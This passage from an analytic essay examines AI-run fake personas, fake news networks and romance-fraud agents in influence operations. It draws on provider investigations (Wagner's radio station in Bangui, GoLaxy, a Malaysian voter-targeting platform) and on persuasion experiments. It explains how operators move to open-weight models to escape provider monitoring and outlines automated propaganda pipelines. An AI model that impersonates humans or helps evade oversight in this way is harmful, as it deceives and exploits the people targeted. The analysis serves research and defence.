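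Uniformity also leaves traces that anybody can find. LKM, the French advertising agency, presented its roughly 70 fake news sites as independent local newsrooms. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. The tone varied by region, but independent newsrooms don't all publish the same article at the same time. The sites also shared hosting, which let Anthropic's investigators connect them to one Claude account. More than 250 X accounts that commented on the articles dated from the same few months as the sites. Human campaigns leave such traces too, as the 1.3 million net neutrality comments from a single template did. Central control makes them more likely because each of the operator's decisions affects the whole network at once.

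Open-weight models seem to avoid much of this problem, because no provider can watch or ban the operator. Olejnik (2025) argues in *AI Propaganda factories with language models* that covert operators have good reason to give up some quality for this privacy. He ran small models on ordinary hardware and gave them eight political personas, such as an aggressive, sarcastic member of the far right. The models wrote 11,520 replies to Reddit discussions, and a version of one of them scored how well each reply fitted its persona. The persona's description affected the results more than the choice of model did, which suggests that an operator could swap models without losing the character.

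Olejnik also found that replies became more extreme when the personas had to answer an opposing argument. This would suit an operator who wants to inflame a debate, but not a company that wants patient, friendly neighbours. He tested only single replies, so the results don't show that Ruth would stay in character through six weeks of the widower's questions. He points out that a persona that never wavers may look suspicious, because real people are less consistent.

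Operators who switch to open-weight models escape the provider's records, filters and power to cut off their accounts. The campaigns reported from Iran, China and Israel in September 2026 ran on such models. Many open-weight models also refuse less often. In tests by Quelle and colleagues, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick complied 67 per cent of the time and Google's Gemma 4 complied 78 per cent of the time. But investigators noticed the 70 sites because of what the sites published, and they would have had the same clue if LKM had run its own model. Agents that can see one another's work may still drift, regardless of who owns the computers they run on.

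The company's own employees can also still leak. According to the earlier calculation, a leak is less likely with five insiders than with 1,000, but each of the five could copy far more. Lyudmila Savchuk left the Internet Research Agency with the documents she had managed to collect in two months. An employee who turned against the artificial neighbours could leave with all six million messages and the instructions behind them. Köbis and colleagues similarly note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people.

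Artificial persons are clearly easier to redirect and record than human proxies, and far fewer people need to know about them. Whether they are more faithful depends on the model and the task. Most models would probably carry out the mild, friendly deception the town's company has in mind more faithfully than most people would. But when ordered to cover up a violent crime, some of the best models in 2026 were less obedient than many human subordinates have been.

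### The radio station in Bangui

Operators can use the same technology to tighten their hold on human staff. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who used Claude to help run a daily propaganda operation through the radio station Lengo Songo. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner had reported that the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, Wagner's influence branch, which Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over in late 2023.

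The operator supplied the topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, briefings and posts. Most of the material Anthropic sampled supported the government and Wagner or attacked France and the opposition. It read like the work of a local journalist. The station broadcast it daily, Telegram channels spread it and local news outlets picked it up. Anthropic put the operation in the fourth of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. The 70 fake news sites reached only the second category. The operator also kept files on opposition politicians, forged government documents and drafted statements for the Russian House, a cultural centre in Bangui.

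Claude also did much of the station's personnel work. It wrote job descriptions, a procedure for dismissing staff after three strikes, and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operator had Claude draw up a scoring system for articles, used it to score the staff's work, and asked Claude whom to keep or fire. Claude objected that the scores gave weight to politics, but the operator kept them.

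The model outright refused one request, in which the operator wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator then turned to stories that relied on anonymous sources. The refusal may have protected the people concerned, but it did not stop the operation, which ended only after All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic and Anthropic removed the account.

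The operator was using AI to spend less on what Jensen and Meckling call monitoring. The town's company could do the same with its hired neighbours, who send six million messages in six weeks. At the model price assumed earlier, software could read every message for about $1,800, while the 111 supervisors and managers would cost about $383,000 even if they earned no more than Carol. The software could flag every neighbour who failed to mention the clinic on Wednesday morning and report any who seemed to be growing fond of a resident.

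This kind of supervision would bring human proxies much closer to artificial ones in fidelity and records, just as AI drafts bring them closer in cost. The company would still not know what Carol says over coffee. It would also have given 1,000 people a new grievance, and each would have a copy of a contract showing what the company demanded of them.

### Rehearsing on simulated residents

An operator might gain more control over targets as well as proxies. In *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, Chaudhary and Penn (2024) warn about "silicon subjects", language models that stand in for individual people, and "silicon societies", which stand in for whole populations. They fear that powerful actors will use these simulations to steer people while claiming only to predict them. Their main evidence that machines can plan what to say to someone is Cicero, a Meta program that plays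 the negotiation game Diplomacy at a human level.

The company could build a simulated widower from his posts and messages to Ruth, try 50 ways of introducing the clinic and send the one that worked best. It could do this for all 20,000 residents on the Tuesday night, before any real resident could object. This would help only if the simulation predicted how the real man would react to a new message from someone he trusts, which is harder than guessing his opinions. Cicero's opponents all wanted to win a game with fixed rules, while the widower's aims are much less clear.

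Simulated audiences can also have gaps. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to estimate how voters in the 2024 US presidential election saw the candidates. Some models refused, including Claude 3 Haiku, which refused for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump. If a model's training makes it avoid certain people or subjects, an operator who rehearses on it may misjudge the audience.

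Rehearsing on a simulated widower would help hired neighbours too, because Carol could deliver the winning message as well as Ruth could. But the company could compare the simulation's answers with the real ones he gave Ruth and correct the simulation every night, whereas if Carol persuaded him over coffee, it would have only her account of what had changed his mind.

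## Whether artificial persons change what people believe and do

The company can send the town six million messages in six weeks for $389,000, but it gains nothing unless residents drop their claims. The fifth premise is that enough targets change what they believe or do for the operator to achieve its goal.

A message persuades people only if they receive it and then accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) take this distinction from the political scientist John Zaller in their study of whether chatbots can persuade voters more cheaply than ordinary campaigning. Experiments mostly test acceptance, because they pay participants to sit through the conversation. Reports on real influence operations mostly concern reception. The experiments now strongly favour AI, but most known operations have attracted little notice.

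### AI against paid persuaders

Until mid-2025, the experiments taken together showed no advantage for AI over humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that language models and humans persuaded about equally well. Results varied widely across studies. Seven of the 12 comparisons used one-off messages, some of them from models as old as GPT-3.

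One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders when a quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. The 708 quiz takers each answered ten questions while a partner in a chat window, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for one of two answers, sometimes the wrong one. Quiz takers chose the answer argued for by Claude 67.5 per cent of the time and the answer argued for by human persuaders 59.9 per cent of the time. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, the figures were 45.7 and 35.4 per cent.

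Another of the seven tested GPT-4 with and without personal information about its opponents, but does not establish that tailoring its arguments helped. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a political or social question for ten minutes with either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and party. With those facts, GPT-4 raised the odds that participants would move towards its side by 81 per cent compared with a human opponent. Without them it had no clear advantage, and human opponents gained nothing from having them. Tailoring therefore seemed to help GPT-4, but Salvi and colleagues reported a calculation error in an *Author Correction* (2026). The difference between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them was not statistically significant (P =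 0.07).

The best comparison so far is much larger and used far better human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed the policy by text for about 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human, and rated their agreement again. The best human persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000. The AI models, all recent ones from leading companies, moved opinion about 13 points more than a non-political chat did.

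| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best of 1,154 workers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice, after some 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8 hours of paid research on issues they chose themselves | 8.3 | 4.6 |
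| The same debaters after coaching | 16 hours of research and 7 of practice, some of it against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the participants who began by opposing the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader. These percentages count people who changed sides, which a shift of ten points does not measure.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behavior by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, participants gave about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21 pence more after talking to Claude Opus 4.6. Donating a few pence is very different from a pollution claim, but the result shows that AI's advantage extends beyond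 answers to survey questions.

### The cost of sounding human

AI seems to persuade people mainly by supplying more facts than a person can. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. Instructing a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51 per cent. Tailoring the conversation to the participant added less than half a point on average, whichever method the researchers used.

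A model's size mattered less than its training. The researchers estimate that ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. A small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o, when other software picked the most promising of at least 12 draft replies. An operator could run the small model on a laptop, but the software that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o.

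The more facts a model supplied, the less accurate they tended to be. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use real information. Models may just produce falsehoods when asked for more facts than they have. Participants in the 2026 experiments were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied when more of its claims were false.

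This way of persuading does not suit an artificial person. In the 2026 experiments, the models wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. No resident would mistake a correspondent who wrote that much that quickly for a neighbour. When Hackenburg and colleagues had the AI write at the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated this version more human-like, but it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters.

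Ruth, the widower's artificial neighbour, would have to accept the same limits to pass as human. Ruth would then persuade about as well as a coached champion debater, and roughly twice as well as an ordinary online worker, who is probably more like Carol. But Carol could match Ruth by sending AI-drafted messages, which the experiment prevented by disabling copy and paste.

Passing as human may add little when an argument rests on facts. Participants in the debates with GPT-4 recognised it as an AI about three times out of four, and it still did at least as well as human opponents. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or similar belief with GPT-4o. The conversations weakened these beliefs whether or not people recognised their partner as AI. A company with a good case could therefore use an openly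 artificial adviser. It would need Ruth for appeals that depend on who is speaking, such as those based on friendship, personal experience or the appearance of a local majority.

### Fading opinions and a week of friendship

Most of the change in opinion wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, people who had talked to AI about Save the Children were no longer more generous than the control group.

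It matters more to some operators than to others that the effects of persuasion fade. A party that talks to voters in January needs the effect to last until November, but the company needs the widower to agree only on the day he signs, because he cannot withdraw his signature if he later changes his mind.

An operator could try to prevent the fading by keeping up the conversation, as Ruth does. Even if her messages were no longer than a person's, Ruth could make several hundred factual claims over 300 messages. No experiment has tested whether so many claims over six weeks would persuade the target further or whether the target would stop listening. The quiz gives some reason to expect that the target would stop listening, since Liu and colleagues found that Claude became less persuasive over the ten questions and human persuaders did not. Quiz takers had by then seen some of Claude's advice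 turn out to be wrong. An artificial neighbour who is wrong about the hospital's study may lose the widower's trust in the same way.

The only experiment on longer relationships comes from research on fraud. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, told volunteers that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was an AI agent. Both partners followed the same plan for building trust, which the researchers had taken from scammers' manuals. Software delayed the agent's replies, broke them into short bursts and added typing errors. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

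Twenty-two people finished the week. They trusted the agent significantly more than the human partner (p = 0.007), and 46 per cent installed its app, while 18 per cent installed the human's. They also sent the agent at least 70 per cent of their messages. Its messages were usually only 10 to 30 words long, so providing a large number of facts cannot explain its success. Volunteers praised it as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive". It sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, but an apology for being forgetful was enough to repair the damage.

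The difference in trust is better evidence than the difference in installations. In a group of 22, installation rates of 46 and 18 per cent represent about ten people and four. Gressel and colleagues give no significance test for that gap. Depending on how many people installed both apps, chance would produce a gap at least this large between 3 and 18 per cent of the time. The agent also recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and some people may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal duties, and a fraudster whose income depends on the target would probably try harder.

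Still, this is the closest anyone has come to testing Ruth against Carol, and Ruth did better. The agent had to pass as a person in writing and remember a week of conversation, and it got more people to do what it asked.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure persuasion outside the laboratory, on people who did not know they were taking part. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite counterarguments and publicly mark replies that change their minds. Over four months, their accounts posted 1,783 AI-written comments. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

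The most successful version tailored its comments to the user and had a success rate of 18 per cent, according to The Decoder. In a draft that iAfrica quotes, the researchers wrote that AI was three to six times as successful as human commenters and that users never suggested AI might have written the comments.

The study had clear ethical faults. The researchers broke the forum's rules and asked nobody for consent. They also told the model that users had consented, The Decoder reported in *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Retraction Watch later learned that they had not followed their ethics committee's recommendations. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the project "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The researchers answered that they had checked every comment for harm, that the forum's users ask for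 opposing arguments, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university formally warned the lead researcher. The team decided not to publish, 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The results are also weaker than the multiples suggest. The human comparison seems to have been whatever ordinary users wrote, and many of them may have spent only a minute on a reply. Marking a comment as persuasive takes almost no effort, and nobody checked whether the change of mind lasted. The forum attracts people who enjoy having their views challenged. And because some accounts invented experiences, the results don't show how much of the persuasion came from good arguments and how much from false testimony. An argument about sexual violence may be more persuasive when it appears to come from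 a victim. If that happened here, passing as a person was part of what persuaded people, but to find out, the researchers would have needed to test the same arguments without the invented experiences.

### How far real operations spread

Operators rarely know whether they have changed anyone's mind, and investigators know even less. Investigators usually measure how far an operation's messages spread. The scale they use most is the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, published in 2020. An operation "breaks out" when its messages spread beyond the accounts and communities where it first posted them.

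| Category | How far the operation spreads | What it would look like in the town |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no breakout | Artificial neighbours fill a thread on the town forum and nobody passes it on |
| 2 | Several platforms with no breakout, or one platform with breakout | The same posts appear on Facebook and X, where nobody shares them |
| 3 | Several platforms, with breakout on more than one | Real residents share the posts on both |
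| 4 | Mainstream media repeat the message | The local newspaper reports a backlash against the pollution claim |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | The mayor quotes the artificial neighbours in a speech |
| 6 | It leads to a policy change or other concrete action, or to a risk of violence | The council withdraws its support for the claim |

Most of the influence operations that Anthropic and OpenAI described in 2026 drew little engagement from real people. The network of 70 invented news sites stayed in the second category, and the International Burke Institute, the fake think tank that Meta exposed in August 2026, attracted only a few hundred followers. The operations that spread most widely used established state media and outlets that worked like them, such as the radio station in Bangui, whose operation reached the fourth category.

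*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) gives examples of propagandists who already had an audience and so did not need a crowd of invented people to reach one. Iranian state propagandists used Claude to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a branch of Russia's state media, used it to produce articles. DiResta thinks AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

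These reports probably understate what AI can do for an operator. Providers sometimes ban an operation while it is still drafting posts, before anyone could have read them. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable and novel, so the cases are not a fair sample of misuse, let alone of operations that nobody has caught.

A more basic problem is that public engagement doesn't measure what happens in private conversations. The dating-app network talked to at least 25,000 people and would still rank at the bottom of the Breakout Scale, because people don't repost private flirtations. If Ruth talked the widower out of his claim, an investigator who counted followers would find no sign of it. The scale suits operations that want an audience, so it would miss most of what the company is trying to do.

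An effect measured in a laboratory may not carry over to the outside world. Experimenters pay people to read 14 minutes of argument, but an operator has to find people who will read it unpaid. Hackenburg and colleagues make this point about their own results, and add that the number of people who see a message usually varies much more than its persuasiveness. An operator who makes a message twice as persuasive but reaches a tenth as many people persuades fewer people overall.

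### Old harms at a lower price

The philosopher Tim Sommers argues against Dennett that the harms Dennett fears are not specific to AI and that most of them already exist. Plenty of evidence supports this. Gangs ran romance frauds, Russia paid people to pose as Americans, and Chinese officials faked public enthusiasm, all without artificial persons.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made a related argument in 2023, that people exaggerate the danger of AI misinformation. They argued that there was already far more misinformation than anyone could read, so producing more would change little unless people wanted more. They added that misinformation did not need to be well made to succeed with people who wanted it, and that tailoring it to individuals had small effects. The 2025 experiments support the point about tailoring, since information about the participant added little.

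Both objections are strong against the idea that AI will flood the public with lies, but weaker against artificial persons who start conversations. People have to look for a dubious article, or at least stop to read it, whereas Ruth writes to the widower first and asks about his cough. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with AI also changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a written message from the same model. Simon and his colleagues were writing mainly about content, before anyone had measured that difference.

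Sommers is right that the harms are old, but a harm can grow when it becomes easier to inflict. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them trafficking survivors. Building trust took so much labour that workers asked each target early on about jobs and savings, and dropped anyone who seemed too poor, too sceptical or too slow to reply. The labour required in effect protected those people from being scammed.

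Suppose a fraudster sends each target 300 messages and one target in a hundred eventually pays. At Carol's wage, 300 messages cost $172.50, so the fraudster would need $17,250 from each victim to break even. At the model price assumed for the town, they cost $9.45, and $945 from each victim would be enough. Many people have $945 but not $17,250, and this old kind of fraud would be a new harm to them.

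In interviews that ended in 2025, all 34 people asked about AI said that the gangs' workers used ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages that a person then sent. None described AI handling a whole relationship, and insiders said that captive workers still cost less than the model. That could change if prices shift or the compounds become less safe from the police.

### A thousand votes or a thousand victims

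Whether the fifth premise holds depends on how many people the operator needs. For example, in a region of a million voters, a side that trails by 10,000 votes has to win over a little more than 5,000 of the other side's voters. If its artificial persons hold long conversations with 50,000 of the other side's voters and 2 per cent switch, it gains 1,000 voters and still loses. Rivals can run artificial persons too, and each voter also hears from friends, newspapers and television.

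A fraudster with the same 50,000 contacts and the same success rate has 1,000 victims. Losses in these frauds often run to tens of thousands of dollars. At $20,000 per victim, the fraudster takes $20 million and spends less than $700,000 on software, staff and models, even if the other 49,000 people ignore every message. Artificial persons can also help without completing the fraud themselves. In the operations that Gressel and colleagues studied, 87 per cent of one division's staff found targets and won their trust, then handed them to senior colleagues who took the money.

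The evidence that artificial persons change mass opinion is weak. They can change minds when people are paid to talk with them, and *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that chatbots often do so better than television advertisements. But no known operation has held such conversations with enough voters to matter, and most of the effect would be gone within a year. An operator might still sway a close vote or make an opinion look more popular than it is, but nobody has shown either happening.

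The premise requires much less for individual exploitation, because the operator can choose its targets, spend weeks on each and profit even if it succeeds with only a tiny share of them. The seven-day experiment suggests that artificial persons can win the necessary trust, and the dating apps show that thousands of people will keep talking to them.

The company in the town is in a position between the party's and the fraudster's. If it wants to turn the town against the whole claim, it has the same problem as the party, and 1,000 artificial neighbours may well fail. But it can also get residents to sign away their claims one at a time. If each abandoned claim saves it $10,000, the campaign pays for itself once 39 residents sign, fewer than one in 500 of those the artificial neighbours befriended.

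## Whether powerful actors gain more than everyone else

Dennett opens his essay by warning that AI lets anybody make counterfeit people. But later he fears that the most powerful people, corporations and governments will use them to lead everyone else into "acquiescing to our own subjugation". Wadler (2023) quotes this later passage with approval in *The Problem with Counterfeit People*. If anybody can make counterfeit people, it isn't obvious why the powerful should gain more from them than everyone else.

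Both accounts can be true, because an operator needs more than the ability to make artificial persons. Similarly, almost anyone can start a website, but most websites have hardly any readers. The sixth premise, that the advantage goes mainly to those who already have power, depends on what else an operator needs and who has it.

### A propaganda factory on a laptop

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) predicted that language models could change which actors run influence operations, partly by making expensive tactics such as personalised messages cheaper. Olejnik's tests of political personas in *AI Propaganda Factories* (2025) suggest that these actors now include individuals. He ran the tests on a powerful laptop, and one of the models comes with Google's Chrome browser.

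Olejnik describes three ways to run a propaganda operation. In a manual operation, a person writes and posts the messages, perhaps with some help from AI. In a semi-automatic one, one model writes drafts, a second model scores them, and a person chooses which to post. In a fully automatic one, a person sets only the goals and rules, and software writes, scores and posts the messages, keeps track of what each persona has said, and measures what works. In TechLetters' *AI propaganda factories*, Olejnik adds that the operator can go to sleep while the software runs.

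He tested only the writing and scoring. The rest is a design, although its components already exist. He therefore concludes that small actors can produce propaganda automatically but still have to get people to read it.

Two of the operators Anthropic caught in 2026 had gone further, each apparently working alone. One, in the Gaibandha district of Bangladesh, rotated through 29 Claude accounts and ran a program called "fake_news_3.py", which produced 15 headlines and three invented stories at a time. A second program scheduled YouTube videos a month ahead. The stories favoured the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising, and Anthropic found no sign that the party had paid for or directed them. The other operator, in Kenya, ordered batches of 50 posts praising a government minister and used the same template to promote shops. Neither seems to have reached many people beyond the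 accounts that carried the material.

People who lack the skill to run influence operations can hire someone who has it. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes a crowded Chinese market of firms that monitor and steer public opinion, where many local vendors sell similar products. Even minor cities with little contact abroad want suppliers who can monitor Western social media and control thousands of fake accounts there.

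### What the cheap messages leave scarce

Suppose the residents who organised the pollution claim raise $20,000 and set up their own artificial neighbours, using free software and volunteers. At Carol's rate of 57.5 cents a message, they could buy about 35,000 messages, or fewer than two per resident. At the model price of 3.15 cents, they could buy 635,000, or 32 per resident. The company's $389,000 buys 34 messages per resident at Carol's rate and 300 from artificial neighbours. Its lead falls from about 19 to 1 to about 9 to 1 because it pays for software and staff that the residents get for free. A resident who has read 32 messages from one side is also unlikely to read all 300 from the other.

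Accounts are harder for the residents to afford. At the earlier estimate of $50 per working account, 1,000 would cost $50,000, well beyond their budget. But the residents also need them less, because real people will already speak up for the claim under their own names. Artificial persons substitute for supporters, so they are most useful to an operator with money and few real ones, such as the company. They help a popular movement less, and the movement would lose more if a newspaper found out.

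Much of the contest therefore depends on assets other than the agents themselves.

| Asset | What it adds | The residents' group | The company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Knowing what to say to whom | Knows many neighbours but keeps few records | Can buy records on all of them |
| Distribution | Getting messages read | Has friends, clubs and the school gate | Can buy advertisements and pay influencers |
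| Money | Replacing banned accounts and trying again | $20,000 | Up to what the claim would cost it |
| Legal protection | Delaying or deflecting blame | Volunteers answer for themselves | Has lawyers, and can work through agencies |
| Ownership of the platform or model | Deciding what people see | None | None, though it could pay an owner |

In a small town, residents may well be better able than a powerful actor to spread a message, because they meet in person at places like the school gate. An operator that wants to influence a whole country can't rely on that kind of contact, so other assets matter more.

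### The GoLaxy documents

The best-documented attempt to combine these assets comes from GoLaxy, a company in Beijing. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) reports that GoLaxy collects social media data, builds a profile of each target, and then approaches the target through AI personas that adapt to the conversation. Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University told The Record, in *The GoLaxy papers*, that a colleague sent him a link to 399 pages of the company's internal documents in April 2025. He and Benson later published them as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

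GoLaxy's data on Taiwan would be very hard for an ordinary buyer to match. The research group Doublethink Lab found that the company's database held about 23 million household registration records from closed databases, roughly one for every person on the island. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that the database also covered nearly 24,000 civic associations and 13,000 religious organisations. GoLaxy planned to sort Taiwanese public figures into hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutrals, with at least 1,000 people in each group.

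According to the documents, GoLaxy's clients include China's internet regulator, its Taiwan Affairs Office and a military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) reports that the company denies affiliation with any government agency, and Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government directly controls it. But Ohlberg notes that GoLaxy had itself publicly named security and military clients. Goldstein says he saw a section on government relationships disappear from the company's website after the New York Times asked it for comment.

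GoLaxy had far more data than personas. One project aimed for at least 100 virtual people who could speak Mandarin, Taiwanese and English in ten scripted situations. The company had nearly 1,000 employees, though most presumably did other work. To avoid detection, it gave each persona its own device, a stable internet address and a consistent time zone, which made adding personas expensive. According to the documents, the company also had limited funds and trouble creating fake people on Facebook. Doublethink Lab could confidently attribute only four accounts to GoLaxy. Ohlberg concludes that fully autonomous systems were still mostly in testing and that most products on the Chinese market relied on human operators.

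Her account of that market supports both sides of the argument. There are many sellers, and no single firm dominates. But the demand she describes comes mostly from party and government bodies, which, unlike any rival, can censor posts at home. A Chinese critic with 1,000 artificial persons would have to get every post past censors who side with the government's commenters. The government loses this advantage abroad, and GoLaxy accordingly called Western platforms "uncontrolled overseas environments".

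### All 222 constituencies

Operators outside government can buy some of the same assets. The platform aimed at Malaysia, which Anthropic traced to the Istanbul company BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, combined about 1,000 fake X accounts with census results, electoral data and millions of voter records. It tailored campaigns to tensions over race, religion and royalty in each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies. The operators also ran an invented news site, Malaysia Pulse, and produced dossiers of made-up allegations against an opposition politician.

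This was a commercial product, so in principle a challenger could have hired it as easily as a government. Anthropic names no paying client. But the operators asked for a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister's account, and they sought a contract with the national communications regulator, the body one might expect to act against fake accounts. Anthropic found no evidence that they got the contract.

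As with GoLaxy, the data covered many more people than the personas did. Spread evenly, 1,000 accounts come to fewer than five per constituency, enough to make a post look popular but not to befriend the voters. The operators' own dashboard recorded millions of views for one official, but nobody has confirmed the figure. Anthropic found no sign that real communities had taken up the material.

### A reporter called Michael Chen

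In the United States, a self-described journalist named Michael Chen, of the news site The Wire by Acutus, emailed Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee and offered only a written interview. Johnston concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was almost certainly software. The site's public code contained settings for an "AI interviewer". A detection tool classed 69 per cent of the site's 94 articles as wholly AI-written and another 28 per cent as partly so.

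Real people answered the site's questions. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with what he believed was a group of independent journalists. According to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, Chen had also contacted the campaign group in February 2026. In the other operations described so far, artificial persons mostly tried to influence the people they talked to. In this one, they collected quotations from interviewees, which made the articles look like real reporting.

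Johnston also tried to find out who was behind the site. Only four posts on X linked to it, and Patrick Hynes, who runs the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a $125 million political committee whose main funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Johnston infers that the committee may have been using the site, but he doesn't document any payments or instructions between these people and organizations. In *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, Landymore calls the links to OpenAI circumstantial.

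Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that the committee and OpenAI both distanced themselves from the site, and accepts that they may be telling the truth. It argues more broadly that American political money passes through so many committees, consultants and agencies that those who pay can usually deny knowing what their money bought. The operator in Gaibandha could not afford this kind of legal protection. It would also protect a client of human proxies, so artificial persons add to an advantage that the rich already had.

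Whoever paid for the site got little for the money, because it had almost no traffic even before Johnston exposed it. People with an audience or a convincing face seem to be a better investment. Obsolete quotes a report that marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to promote a message about the threat from China for Leading the Future's sister organisation. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes a business in which "ghost creators" reached millions of viewers with nearly identical videos attacking Democrats, written by AI and presented on screen by hired people.

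Technology companies can also decide how widely such material spreads. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that ChatGPT drew on sites of unknown origin aimed at key races for the US House of Representatives, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Acutus, which had few readers, had made its site easy for AI systems to read, perhaps hoping that chatbots would bring it more.

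### Agents that work for the platform

The owner of a widely used AI assistant may not need artificial persons. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect people to rely on AI agents for most of what they now do online, such as shopping, reading the news and answering email. They use the term "platform agent" for an agent that a platform company controls and designs to serve the company's interests.

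Lazar and Benn had earlier argued that targeted advertising rarely sways any one person, because it relies on statistical guesses about millions of people. Kapoor and colleagues think a platform agent could influence an individual much more, since it would have as much information about its user as a close friend does. Suppose the widower asks such an agent to summarize his post every morning. If the pollution company has paid the agent's owner, the agent could put the law firm's letter last and describe it as an advertisement. It could do this without pretending to be human, and the widower would have no other summary to check against the agent's.

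Kapoor and colleagues think established companies are likely to control these agents. Such companies already have users, whose habits provide training data. They have also spent billions on AI and want a return, and they can buy or undercut smaller rivals. The researchers accept that agents also give newcomers a rare chance to unseat the incumbents, but a newcomer that succeeded might take over the same position. Kapoor and colleagues would prefer "agent advocates", which run on the user's own computer or a private server and answer only to the user. An advocate might warn the widower about Ruth.

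This is a forecast, and Kapoor and colleagues do not report a company that has steered its users this way. The argument also differs from the one about artificial persons, because the user knows the agent is an AI. It supports Danaher's doubt that person-like AI is the main threat to freedom. If the forecast is right, power would be most concentrated where no impersonation is needed.

Platform owners also have power over artificial persons, because they decide how hard to look for them. *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025) discusses how platforms have cut back the teams that investigate fake accounts. These cuts help every operator, large or small. But an owner can also choose whose fake accounts to pursue, a power that operators can't buy from a software vendor.

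### Replacing officials and soldiers

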